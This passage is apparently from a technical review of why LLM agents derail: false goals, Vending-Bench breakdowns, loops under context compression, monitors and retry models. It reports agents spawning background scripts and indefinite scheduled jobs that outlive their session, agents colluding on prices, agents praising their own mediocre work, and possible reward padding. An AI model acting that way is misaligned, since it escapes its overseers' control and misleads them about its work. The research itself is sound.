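The failed searches do little to correct the goal, even for a careful reasoner. Suppose the TEA, if it exists, is equally likely to be in any of 50 places, and someone starts out 99% sure that it exists. The first empty place lowers the odds by only 2%. After 49 empty places, they should still think the TEA is about twice as likely to exist as not. The model was similarly convinced at the start, and its summaries may not have kept a full list of the places it had tried. Seeing the guard accept a bottle of water would settle the matter at once, but an agent looking for TEA has little reason to offer one.

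Clearing the context would remove the copies of the false goal, but the same weights could produce it again. The prompt for Zhang's second run addressed this more specifically by telling the model to act as a player new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. Google says this seems to have worked at least partially, since the second run avoided several hallucinations from other games, but it may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge in a few critical places. The second run finished in 406.5 hours, half the time of the first, but not all of that improvement can be attributed to the prompt, because the second run also used a later version of the model and had the finished harness from the start.

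These runs also include something closer to a comparison of contexts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble with mazes in which the exit looks near but the only route to it is a long detour. The harness included a tool called `pathfinder`, which was the same model with a separate prompt that told it to simulate a path-finding algorithm. When asked to solve one of these mazes in one go, `pathfinder` succeeded on its first attempt, so the model could do the task in at least one context. However, the tool's prompt differed from the main agent's in both instructions and length, so this success does not show what had been holding the main agent back. When the main agent's Pokémon were low on health, it kept repeating in its reasoning that it had to heal them or escape, and it sometimes stopped using `pathfinder` altogether.

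Context length may also have contributed. As the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal, and measuring how often it happens would require counts over many runs.

A long record of failure does not always trap an agent. On the game's Cycling Road, where the slope pushes the player south, two tiles can be left only by going north, and doing that on foot takes faster button presses than the harness could send. The agent landed on one of these tiles and spent four hours trying to leave by walking, using an escape rope and using the move DIG. It then got out with FLY, a move that carries the player to any town already visited. Without a Pokémon that knew FLY, it would have been in an environment dead end created by the harness, since a person with an ordinary Game Boy could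 have walked off the tile.

### Shopkeepers that gave up with money in the bank

The false belief in the Pokémon run came from training, whereas most false beliefs in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulated business, came from misreading an email. The study tested models from 2024 and the first weeks of 2025, so its results are dated, but its published transcripts show more of the process than most reports do.

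The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a daily fee of $2. It finds suppliers by web search, orders by email, and directs a second agent that fills the machine and collects the cash. At each step the harness shows the model the last 30,000 tokens of its history. The model can also save notes, which have no size limit. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs.

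Derailments usually began with a supplier's confirmation that gave an expected delivery date. When that day came, the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although they might come later in the day. It told the second agent to fill the machine, and this caused an error because the goods were not there. The agent then tried to solve a problem that would have gone away by the next morning.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run went this way, and the model also misremembered the rules, writing that the business would fail after ten days without sales. It searched for a support team that did not exist, sent a notice that it was closing the business, and was then confused that the daily fee still applied. It reported the fee to the FBI as financial crime. Whenever it produced text without a tool call, the harness sent the same line telling it to continue its mission, and the model answered that the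 business was dead. One of these answers put the losses at $24 and the remaining funds at $476. The business could have continued with that much money and its orders still on the way. Instead, the run went on for more than 650 further messages in which the model did no business.

The 30,000-token window should eventually have pushed the original mistake out of the context, but this probably did not help because the model restated the false claim in almost every reply, so there was always a recent copy. Something similar may explain o3-mini's worst run. After a mistake about a delivery, the model began writing its tool calls as ordinary sentences, which the harness could not execute. It continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended, with each new sentence following many others like it.

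These runs meet part of the definition of a context dead end, because the environment was intact and the same model could do the job from the start. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished three of its five runs with more than it began with and averaged $2,218, against $844 for the one person who tried the task. But nobody tested whether a fresh context at message 400 of the failed run would have let it recover.

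One agent recovered without help. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that its business had failed, and gave no useful response for hundreds of messages. Then it began telling a story about itself in the third person, in which the agent listlessly opened its inbox. It then noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to fill the machine, sent the second agent to try again, and made some sales. The email was enough to end the false belief and had been available for a long time, but only a change in the style of the text led the model to look at it. With a limit of 1,000 messages, this run would have counted as another that never recovered.

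### Whether derailment coincided with a full context

Backlund and Petersson asked whether a growing context could explain the breakdowns. For each of nine models, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the history first filled the 30,000-token window. Once the window is full, the input stops growing because new messages push out old ones. Sales stopped well after the window had filled for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (day 102 against day 51) and o3-mini (86 against 52). For three Gemini models, the gap was six days or less. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on day 25, both before the window was full. The correlation between the two days was 0.167, and they concluded that growing input length cannot be the sole explanation.

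The correlation is a poor guide because it depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose window filled only on day 111. Without that model, the correlation rises to 0.81, but this is also weak evidence. Models differ in how many messages they use per simulated day, and a model that uses few will reach both events at a late date even if the events are unrelated.

A better test varies the window size and keeps the same model. Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger windows did worse. Performance also declined over time at 10,000 tokens, a small fraction of what the model can accept, so the decline can't have required a long input. More old text in the context may still have made it worse. Neither finding is firm, because each setting had only five runs and results varied widely between runs.

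They also tested whether agents with a small context window would make up for it by taking notes, but these agents did not use the note-taking tools noticeably more than agents with a larger one. In its runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary into its scratchpad every day and never read one back.

### Later versions and real businesses

Andon Labs has since made the task harder. The second version simulates a full year, with five runs per model, and includes complications such as adversarial suppliers and delays (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2* results page). In a further version, Arena, several agents compete, each running one machine (listed among earlier benchmarks in *AutoVend*, 2026).

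Reports about newer models describe other kinds of failure. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) covers an Arena test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 emailed one another and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 ended with the highest average balance, $11,182. Nothing in the article resembles the letters to the FBI. This suggests that current models derail less in this task, but a short news item about a competition might not mention a run that quietly stopped selling.

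The agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm made a subtler mistake. Petersson says the team asked the agent, which by then ran on GPT, to justify the opening hours. It went through the sales records and answered that the current hours were best because there were no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at other times.

Every line in that record is true, unlike the remark about the blocked port in the invented example. The record shows no early customers because the agent never opened the café early. More records of the same kind would only strengthen the wrong conclusion, and starting afresh would not help if the new context included the same sales file. An agent can get out only by doing something its records give it no reason to do, such as opening an hour earlier for a week, or by working out that a closed café cannot sell anything. The café kept trading, so the agent missed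 an improvement but could still do its job.

### Agents that keep each other busy

When two agents write to each other, each one's output becomes part of the other's context. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents ran around the clock on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, with email, a shell, files for long-term memory and Discord accounts. Ash and Flux, the two agents in the paper's case on loops, ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model.

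Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more. The researchers then tried four ways to produce a real loop.

They first asked Ash to keep checking its files for recent changes until it found none. Ash checked for about three minutes at growing intervals and stopped. Next they made the check itself modify the file, so the stopping condition could never be met. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition rather than looping itself, and reported that the setup was complete. The scripts ran on the machine, so clearing Ash's context would have left them running with no agent aware of them.

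In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their projects. Discord tagged Flux's own messages with its user ID, and Flux thought they came from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code so that the supposed twin could compare. Ash described the mistake correctly but didn't step in, and Flux resolved the confusion by itself after about six minutes. The text in Flux's context was accurate, but Flux was wrong about who had written it. A provenance swap could test for this kind of error.

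The fourth attempt worked when a researcher who owned neither agent told both to answer every message from the other with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents were following an instruction that had no end, and every reply triggered the next one. They were not repeating a call and getting the same result, as in a loop, because they moved on to new topics and designed a protocol for coordinating their work. They had not reached a dead end either, since they had no goal that they were failing to reach. The remedy is therefore different, and clearing both contexts would help only if the instruction disappeared along with the conversation. Flux had also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

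### Stopping early, and a remedy that became unnecessary

An agent can also fail by finishing too soon. Anthropic reports that some models show "context anxiety", in which they begin to wrap up their work as they approach what they believe is their context limit. Because this limit is the model's own estimate, an agent can stop while it still has plenty of room. Early stopping is harder to spot in a log than a loop, because the run ends normally with a closing message. That message may not reveal the problem, since Anthropic also found that agents asked to judge their own work tend to praise it even when it is plainly mediocre.

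Anthropic's example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, which built software in sessions of several hours. Compaction was not enough to solve the shortage of context space, and Anthropic attributes this to the agent not starting again with a fresh context. Its engineers switched to context resets with a structured handoff note, which worked but made the harness more complicated, used more tokens and took longer.

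It is unclear why handoff notes worked and summaries did not, since a summary can leave as much free space. One possible reason is that a summary continues the conversation and still reads like the late stage of a long job, while a handoff note starts a new conversation. Testing this would require forking a run at the moment of compaction and presenting the same facts as a summary in one branch and as a note to a new agent in the other. Anthropic's posts give an engineer's judgement without success rates, so we can't tell from them how much the resets helped. Whether a reset imposed by the harness should count as the agent's own recovery is a separate question.

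After the model changed to Claude Opus 4.5, the engineer who had built the resets dropped them and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. In the account of the coding experiments, Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour. In *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic goes further, writing that the behaviour was gone when the same harness ran on the new model and that the resets had become "dead weight". The comparison is fairly clean, but again the post gives no counts.

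The formal definition allows for this, because $R_\pi(w,c)$ depends on both the model and the harness. Compaction led to early stopping with Sonnet 4.5, where resets did not, but it was fine with Opus 4.5. A finding that some kind of context stops the agent therefore applies to one model in one harness, and may not hold when either changes. The Pokémon run shows that the harness matters too, since its goal list, which the model rereads, and its critic, which reads the same text, gave a false idea more places to persist.

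A team that keeps its old remedies may run resets it no longer needs, but switching to a new model may also remove a remedy the team didn't know it relied on. To find out which parts of the harness still mattered, Anthropic's engineer first cut it back drastically. The result did not match the original, and it was hard to tell which missing piece was to blame, so he went back to removing one component at a time. With Claude Opus 4.6, he could also stop dividing the work into sprints, which had kept earlier models coherent. He kept a separate agent that checked the finished application because it still caught real faults on tasks at the edge of what the model could do alone.

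## Counts over whole runs: repeated calls and the effect of compressing the history

Single cases show that an agent can get stuck, but measuring how often this happens requires an event that a program can recognise without a person reading each log. A short program can detect when an agent asks for something it has already received, though no simple program can tell that an agent is looking for an item that doesn't exist. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, counted these repeated calls in agents with full and compressed histories, tested why they happen, and trained several models to stop repeating calls.

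### What counts as a loop

Let $a_t$ be the tool call at step $t$ and $o_t$ the observation it returns. A function $\kappa$ evens out differences in spacing and argument order, so that two versions of the same call match. Each step then has a signature $x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t)$, and step $t$ is a *looping action* if

$$x_t = x_i \quad \text{for some } i < t.$$

The two observations must match byte for byte. A run loops if it contains at least one looping action, and the *loop rate* is the share of runs that loop.

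In one of the runs, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It had one tool that finds an unvisited server and another that marks a server as visited. The agent searched from row 3, column 0, and got the server at that position. It made the same search twice more and got the same result, because it had not marked the server. It marked the server later in the run.

A run can therefore be labelled looping without being stuck, since a single repeat is enough. OpenHands, an open-source coding harness, flags an agent only when the same action has returned the same result four times. Exact matching also flags some agents that aren't stuck and misses some that are. An agent that checks twice whether a long job has finished, and reads "running" both times, counts as looping although it is behaving sensibly. The agent in the port example was stuck, but few of its 39 attempts would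 count as repeats because it kept trying different workarounds.

Chen and colleagues also tried looser rules, including one that counted calls to the same tool with slightly different arguments. With a full history, these near-duplicates appeared in 76% of tasks and were more common in tasks the agent solved, so the rule mostly detected ordinary exploration.

### Loop rates with and without summaries

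Most of the counts come from CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming problems into tasks an agent solves through tool calls. The main agent was Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025 with 8 billion parameters, which had at most 30 turns for each of 300 test tasks. When its history passed 4,096 tokens, the harness kept the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages. The same model summarised everything in between, and was instructed to keep exact values and the actions already taken.

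Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history. Summarising the history raised the rate to 51.0% at a threshold of 8,192 tokens, 57.3% at 4,096 and 64.7% at 2,048. Cutting off old text at 4,096 tokens without summarising it raised the rate to 65.3%. Looping actions made up 6.6% of all actions with the full history and 24.8% with summaries at 4,096 tokens, while the share of tasks solved fell from 31.7% to 25.1%.

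| Model | Summarises above | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 tokens | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4,096 tokens | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 tokens | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1,400 tokens | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 1,400 tokens | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,400 tokens | 33.1% | 61.9% |

The Gemini rows compare the same tasks in both columns and include only those in which the history grew long enough to need a summary. Long runs loop more often even with a full history, so including short full-history runs in the comparison would exaggerate the effect of summarising. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it would make loops seem 2.9 times as common with summaries, rather than 1.9 times.

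The thresholds are tiny because the experiment had to force summaries into runs of about 15 steps. Current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a harness in real use summarises far later and far less often per step. The experiment's rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a commercial coding agent loops.

### Losing the record and failing to use it

An agent with a compressed history might repeat calls because it no longer has a record of them. Chen and colleagues tested this on 300 histories from 253 tasks, each ending after a summary, just before Qwen3-8B chose its next action. They made two versions of each history, one with the latest completed call and its result and one without, and sampled the next action eight times from each. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was there and in 48.8% when it was missing.

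Without a record of the call, repeating it is reasonable, because the context looks much like the one that first led the model to make the call. In a related test, the researchers took 150 points where runs had looped and sampled the model again from the history before the repeated action's first run. The model chose that action in 74% of samples.

The 48.8% overstates the effect of a real summary, because this harness always keeps the most recent messages and would not have deleted the latest call. A more realistic test sampled the model at 150 points where an agent had looped. The model repeated the old call in 15.3% of samples with the original record in place and in 43.3% with the record deleted. When the summary included one line stating the call and its result, the rate was 16.5%. A short mention of the call in the summary can therefore prevent most of these repeats.

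The agent looped in 29.0% of runs even with its full history in the context, so missing records can't be the whole explanation. Under compression, 25.2% of runs repeated a call whose record was still in the context word for word, and another 32.1% repeated only calls that the harness had replaced with a summary. Most of the increase under compression therefore involved calls whose original record was gone.

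Small lapses add up over a run. If an agent had a 3.3% chance of repeating its latest call at every step, about a third of runs with 12 steps would contain a repeat, which is close to the rate with a full history. (The real chance is not constant. In the full-history runs, 2.3% of the first five steps were looping actions, against 13.9% of steps 15 to 19.)

The model did make some use of the record's contents. At 80 points where an earlier identical call had returned a different result, so trying again made sense, it repeated the call in 51.7% of samples with the record present. At points where the earlier call had returned the same result, it did so in 16.5%. These tests concern calls that ran and returned something, but Gumaan found that the record of a *failed* call made much smaller models more likely to write that call again.

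### What one summary does to the next few actions

Counting loops over whole runs cannot show which summary caused the damage. Chen and colleagues point to *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) as the study closest to their own. It forks runs at the moment of compaction and uses AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps through programming interfaces. An agent in AppWorld can look up almost anything it has forgotten, so a bad summary rarely loses information permanently. The agent and the summariser were both MiniMax-M3, a 2026 model.

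One experiment restored the same app state at 590 compactions and ran the agent for up to five actions with two different contexts. One context held the previous summary and the recent steps in full, and the other held the new summary and only the latest turn. Across 4,640 continuations, the agent made 0.108 more errors on the first action with the new summary, or about one extra error in every nine continuations. Repeats of earlier calls rose less at first and then increased from the second action on. This order makes sense if the agent first acts on something it no longer has quite right and then looks it up again.

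A separate measurement compared the probabilities of the agent's next action under shortened histories with those under the full history, on a scale from 0 (the same) to 1 (entirely different). The difference was 0.149 when the agent had an old summary plus the recent steps in full, 0.233 when a new summary covered those steps instead, and 0.289 when they were left out. By this measure, summarising the recent steps preserved only about 40% of the influence they had in full.

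Summaries also made agents worse at recognizing when to stop. Min and colleagues took the last decision of finished runs and sampled it again. With a budget of about 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples when it had a summary, 66.6% when it had the full history, and 77.2% when the harness had dropped the oldest text. Agents with summaries tended to carry on after they had finished, unlike Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stopped too early as its context filled.

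Errors can also pass from one summary to the next. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and several other coding agents build each new summary from the previous one instead of from the full history. The summariser must also decide what to keep before it is clear what the agent will need next.

Compression reduced how reliably the model solved tasks more than it reduced how many it could solve. With its full history, MiniMax-M3 solved 94% of 168 AppWorld test tasks at least once in two attempts and 77% both times. With a standard summary prompt and a compression threshold of 4,096 tokens, it solved 83% at least once and 60% both times. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found the same pattern with GPT-5.6 Luna. It traced severe damage to a small number of compactions, while most added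 only a little extra work.

An agent can make up for lost context with extra tool calls, so its success rate alone can hide the damage from compression. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), compressing the context to a tenth of its size raised the number of tool calls per run from 39.5 to 77.1. Calls that looked up information nearly tripled, while calls that carried out work fell slightly. The completion rate fell by 17 points at this setting, the harshest, and did not clearly fall at milder ones.

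Better instructions to the summariser recovered much of the loss in AppWorld. Min and colleagues generated several summaries at each of 12 compactions, ranked them by how many errors and repeats followed, and had a model rewrite the summary prompt to favour the better ones. MiniMax-M3's average success rose from 71.4% to 77.1%, compared with 85.7% without compression. The same prompt raised Kimi K2.7 Code from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above its score without compression. At first, when code failed because a summary had given a variable the wrong name, the rewriting model often added a rule that variables from earlier sessions are lost. The agent's instructions contradicted this rule, so the researchers had to show them to the rewriting model too.

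### A training campaign in which the summaries failed

The report on *T1* describes one campaign to train an agent for command-line tasks in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The context budget did not match the summary length the harness requested. When a summary failed, the harness fell back on a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated work they had completed, the average run grew from 22 to 30 turns, and more runs hit their time limits.

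Nothing crashed, and the campaign kept producing runs and rewards for the model to learn from. A longer average run could have meant that the agent was learning to work more thoroughly or padding its runs to collect reward. The engineers warn against penalizing length, since this would not repair the memory loss. They recommend checking what the agent still remembers after each compaction and whether it redoes work whose results it has lost.

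The report gives no loop rate, and some of the repeated work may have returned different output, in which case it would not count as looping. The report also doesn't compare the campaign with an otherwise identical one in which summaries worked. Still, the explanation is easy to accept because the failure rate is so high and repeating finished work follows so directly from losing the record of it.

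### Ledgers, blockers and reminders

Forgetting does not seem to be the only cause of loops, because agents also looped when their summaries explicitly listed past actions. Chen and colleagues tried several such summaries with Qwen3-8B, and between 52.0% and 62.7% of runs looped. The worst was a ledger of actions already tried, which did no better than an ordinary summary. On Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a structured trace of past actions gave the highest loop rate of the five compression methods tested. Letting the agent retrieve old entries from a memory store worked better, with a loop rate of 42.7%, but this was still well above the rate with a full history.

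The tests also included controls that act while the agent runs. One blocks any call that repeats an earlier one and returns the old result with a warning. Others wait until a detector flags the agent as stuck, then ask the model to criticise its own behaviour, give it a reminder, or end the run.

| Qwen3-8B on CodeGym | Runs that loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |
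| Ordinary summary | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Summary with action ledger | 62.7% | 23.3% | 15.5 |
| Blocker for repeated calls | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Self-criticism when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Reminder when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| Ending the run when stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
| More random sampling (temperature 0.7) | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 |
| Training on the agent's own loops | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

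The blocker's 46.7% includes calls that it refused. Counting only the calls that ran, the rate is 5.7%. But the agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, against 69.8% without the blocker. The model wrote out each refused call in full, received the same answer as before, and solved no more tasks than without the blocker. Such a rule can also return an outdated answer if the world has changed since the first call.

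### One warning, two outcomes

A reminder can also do harm when the agent isn't stuck. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a pair of examples from WebShop, a simulated online shop, with Qwen3.5-9B as the agent. A monitoring system called AgentGuard sent a fixed warning when the page seemed to show no progress. In one task, the agent was repeating fruitless searches, and the warning got it out of the loop.

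In the other task, the agent had found the product and was choosing options. The same warning appeared because choosing an option leaves the page unchanged, and a rule that checks only the page can't distinguish an agent filling in a form from a stalled one. The agent left the page, which discarded its choices, and bought the item without them. The loop detector of Chen and colleagues would probably not have given a warning here, because choosing two different options takes two different calls.

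AgentGuard raised the mean reward over 100 WebShop tasks from 0.170 to 0.258 but made no clear difference in AppWorld. Ji and colleagues built a monitor that diagnoses the type of failure before it intervenes, then shows the agent only a few lessons that match the diagnosis. With this monitor, the reward on WebShop reached 0.468. When they removed the check for whether help was needed, it fell to 0.136, lower than with no monitor. Keeping the whole collection of lessons in the context also hurt, which fits with the idea that advice about a failure can mislead an agent that isn't failing in that way.

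In the study, runs were forked at 200 points where the monitor was going to offer advice. One copy received the advice and the other continued without it. The agent got over the immediate problem in 60.5% of the copies with advice and 33.5% of those without, so about a third of the agents the monitor flagged would have recovered unaided. The final score was better with advice in 74 pairs, the same in 101 and worse in 25. The same 9-billion-parameter model judged whether the agent had recovered, and human annotators agreed with its judgement in 82% of the cases they checked.

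### Training an agent on its own loops

The best results against loops came from changing the model's weights. Chen and colleagues had the agent work on separate training tasks and searched its runs for looping actions. For each one, they took the context $x$ just before it, the looping action $y^-$, and $y^+$, the first later action in the same run that was a different call and not itself a repeat. In the server example, the extra search is $y^-$ and marking the server is $y^+$. They discarded cases where the agent never got out of the loop. The method needs no correct answers or human labels, and 82.6% of the pairs came from runs in which the agent failed its task.

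They trained on these pairs with *direct preference optimization*, a standard technique for making a model favour one output over another. The loss for each pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when the useful action becomes more likely relative to the looping one, each measured against the original model.

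After training on 8,000 pairs, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1% of runs, down from 57.3%, and took 4.7 steps per task, down from 15.0. But it solved 25.9% of tasks, barely up from 25.1%. Larger models trained on their own pairs gained more. The share of tasks solved rose from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B, with loop rates between 12% and 13%.

The training mostly taught the 8B model to avoid the looping action, which became far less likely. The useful action also became slightly less likely. At 250 points where the original model had looped, the trained one repeated the looping action in 6.0% of cases, down from 15.6%, but was no more likely to choose the action that had broken the loop. Instead, it submitted a final answer in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%.

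An agent that stops early has less time to loop. The researchers express this as a limit. Suppose each action after the first summary has at least a chance $\delta$ of being a repeat, given what the agent can see. An agent that averages at most $\varepsilon$ looping actions per task can then average at most $\varepsilon/\delta$ actions after the first summary. With $\delta = 0.2$ and an average of one looping action allowed per task, the limit is five actions. To take more actions without looping more, the agent must get better at telling a repeat from a new action.

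Training did reduce looping. Looping actions fell from 22.3% to 4.1% of the actions taken at steps 5 to 9, which shorter runs alone cannot explain. But a low loop rate can be misleading. A model trained with a higher learning rate looped in 0.7% of runs, took 1.6 steps per task and solved only 19.3% of tasks.

### Whether loops cause failure

In all six Qwen and Gemini models that Chen and colleagues compared under compression, looping runs failed more often than loop-free ones. Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its looping runs and 68% of the rest, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% and 12%. Loops could cause failure by using up turns and filling the context with useless text. But they could also be a by-product of hard tasks, which lead to long runs with more chances to repeat something. Qwen3-8B did loop more often in longer runs. Under compression, it looped in 33% of runs of 6 to 10 steps and 69%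 of runs of 11 to 20 steps.

If loops caused the whole gap in failure rates, reducing them should raise success by roughly that gap times the fall in the loop rate. For Qwen3-8B, that is 17% times 51 points, or about 9 points. The actual gain was 0.8 points, so at this model size loops seem to be mainly a sign of runs that would have failed anyway. The blocker stopped nearly all repeated calls from running without changing success, which supports this reading.

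For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation predicts a gain of about 7 points, and the actual gain was 7.2. The close match may be partly luck, because it rests on a single run of the trained model over 300 tasks, where a difference of 7 points is only about two standard errors. Training may also have changed more than how often the model loops. Still, the match is what one would expect if loops were making this model fail tasks it could otherwise solve.

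A low loop rate is neither necessary nor sufficient for better results. More random sampling raised Qwen3-8B's loop rate to 63.3% and its success rate to 29.3%. Training it only on pairs from other kinds of tasks left the loop rate almost unchanged, at 55.3%, but raised the success rate to 31.3%. Each result comes from a single run, so a few points of the gain may be noise.

The difference between model sizes may depend on what the agent does after it stops repeating itself. On 164 tasks, the trained 8B model answered within four steps on average. It solved 30.1% of those runs in 2.7 steps, while the original model took 13.0 steps to solve the same share. The ten additional steps did not raise the original model's success rate, so the obstacle on these tasks was probably the model's ability. Summarising had lowered Qwen3-32B's success rate by 9.0 points, and training recovered 7.1 of them,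 which suggests that many of those failures came from how the model handled its own record. However, training also raised its success rate with a full history from 46.3% to 51.3%, so part of the gain is unrelated to compression. Running the blocker on the larger models would be a more direct test, because the blocker removes repeated calls without changing the weights, but its published results cover only Qwen3-8B.

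## Retrying after a failure: a mathematical model and an experiment that disagree

When an attempt fails, the harness can leave it in the context or delete it before the agent tries again. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues from a mathematical model that clearing the context before a retry always helps. But when Gumaan tried deletion on a small agent, the agent repeated failed calls more often than with any other harness in the comparison. The two disagree mainly because Yang treats each clean retry as a new random draw, whereas Gumaan's agent always took its most likely action and so made the same mistake again from the same context.

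### The restart model

In Yang's Context-Contaminated Restart Model, a task is a chain of $T$ tool calls, and an attempt succeeds only if every call does. On the first attempt, each call fails with probability $\varepsilon_0$. A failed attempt stays in the context and contaminates it, so on later attempts each call fails with a higher probability $\varepsilon_1$. The chance that a whole attempt succeeds is

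$$p_i = (1-\varepsilon_i)^T,$$

where $i$ is 0 for a clean context and 1 for a contaminated one. A long chain magnifies small differences. Over ten calls, an error rate of 2% per call gives an 82% chance of success, and an error rate of 10% gives 35%.

Contamination is all or nothing in this model, so five failed attempts do no more harm than one. The first attempt succeeds with probability $p_0$ and every later one with probability $p_1$. All $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$, and the chance of at least one success is therefore

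$$P(\text{success within } K \text{ tries}) = p_0 + (1-p_0)\left[1-(1-p_1)^{K-1}\right].$$

Yang applies the formula to figures from Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, a company's account of its own coding agent, which used 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The agent solved 76.1% of the benchmark's 500 software issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. So $p_0 = 0.761$, and the formula gives 0.812 for $K = 3$ if $p_1 = 0.113$:

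$$0.761 + 0.239 \times (1 - 0.887^2) = 0.761 + 0.239 \times 0.213 = 0.812.$$

If the three attempts had been independent, each with a 76.1% chance of success, the overall success rate would have been $1 - 0.239^3 = 0.986$. The agent's actual success rate was 17.4 percentage points lower.

To turn these into error rates per call, Yang assumes chains of eight calls. Then $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.034 and $\varepsilon_1$ is 0.239, so an agent that has failed once would make errors about seven times as often. This ratio depends on the assumed length, rising from 3.7 for a single call towards 8 for very long chains. If the model were right, a 99% chance of solving a task would take 4 clean attempts or 28 contaminated ones.

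### Why the fit is weak evidence

Yang reports that the model fits the data with an error below 0.001, but the model has two unknown probabilities and the data consist of only two numbers. Yang calculated $p_1$ from the same 81.2% that the formula is then used to predict, so the formula would have matched that figure whatever the agent had done. The paper's 30,000 simulated trials also agree closely with the formula, but they simulate the mathematical model, so they check the algebra and provide no evidence about agents.

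An explanation without contamination fits equally well. Suppose the agent has a 93.7% chance of solving 81.2% of the tasks on each independent attempt, and never solves the rest. It then solves $0.812 \times 0.937 = 76.1\%$ of the tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three.

| | Restart model | Mix of solvable and unsolvable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on the first attempt | 76.1% | 76.1% |
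| Solved within two attempts | 78.8% | 80.9% |
| Solved within three attempts | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| Solved within ten attempts | 91.9% | 81.2% |
| Chance that a second attempt succeeds after a failure, context kept | 11.3% | 20% |
| Chance that a second attempt succeeds after a failure, context cleared | 76.1% | 20% |

The mix is an extreme case, but any difference in difficulty between tasks makes repeated tries succeed less often than they would if they were independent. This is because a first failure is a sign that the task is hard. In the repeated runs of Shen and colleagues, the larger agent never solved 19% of the tasks, although no run had access to an earlier one. The close match with the 18.8% of unsolvable tasks in the mix is a coincidence, but the result shows that such a mix is realistic.

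Results for ten attempts per task would easily distinguish the two explanations, but Verdent published results only for one and three attempts. It also didn't say whether the failed attempt stayed in the context. It describes "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" and compares them to the way developers explore solutions through trials and rollbacks. If the harness rolled the conversation back between attempts, the first attempt could not have contaminated the second.

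Yang's other data, from two agents that retried from a fresh start, make the problem worse. USEagent, the subject of *Unified Software Engineering Agent as AI Software Engineer* (2025), solved 33.2% of tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, whereas independent attempts would have solved 86.7%. OpenHands went from 26.8% to 44.1%, compared with 79.0% for independent attempts. These shortfalls of 37 and 35 points are about twice Verdent's, though over five attempts rather than three. Putting the USEagent figures into the restart formula gives $p_0 = 0.332$ and $p_1 = 0.068$, which looks like severe contamination even though the experiment had none.

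Yang attributes these shortfalls to some tasks being harder than others and calls this a distinct open problem. But the tasks Verdent used must also vary in difficulty, and in the restart model, context accounts for all of that agent's shortfall. Contamination may well explain some of it, but the published figures don't show whether it does, or how much.

The conclusion that clearing the context always helps also comes from an assumption in the model, not from the data. If a failed attempt can only raise the error rate, as the model assumes, a clean retry must beat a contaminated one. Harnesses keep failed attempts so that the agent can learn from the error messages, and the model doesn't allow for that.

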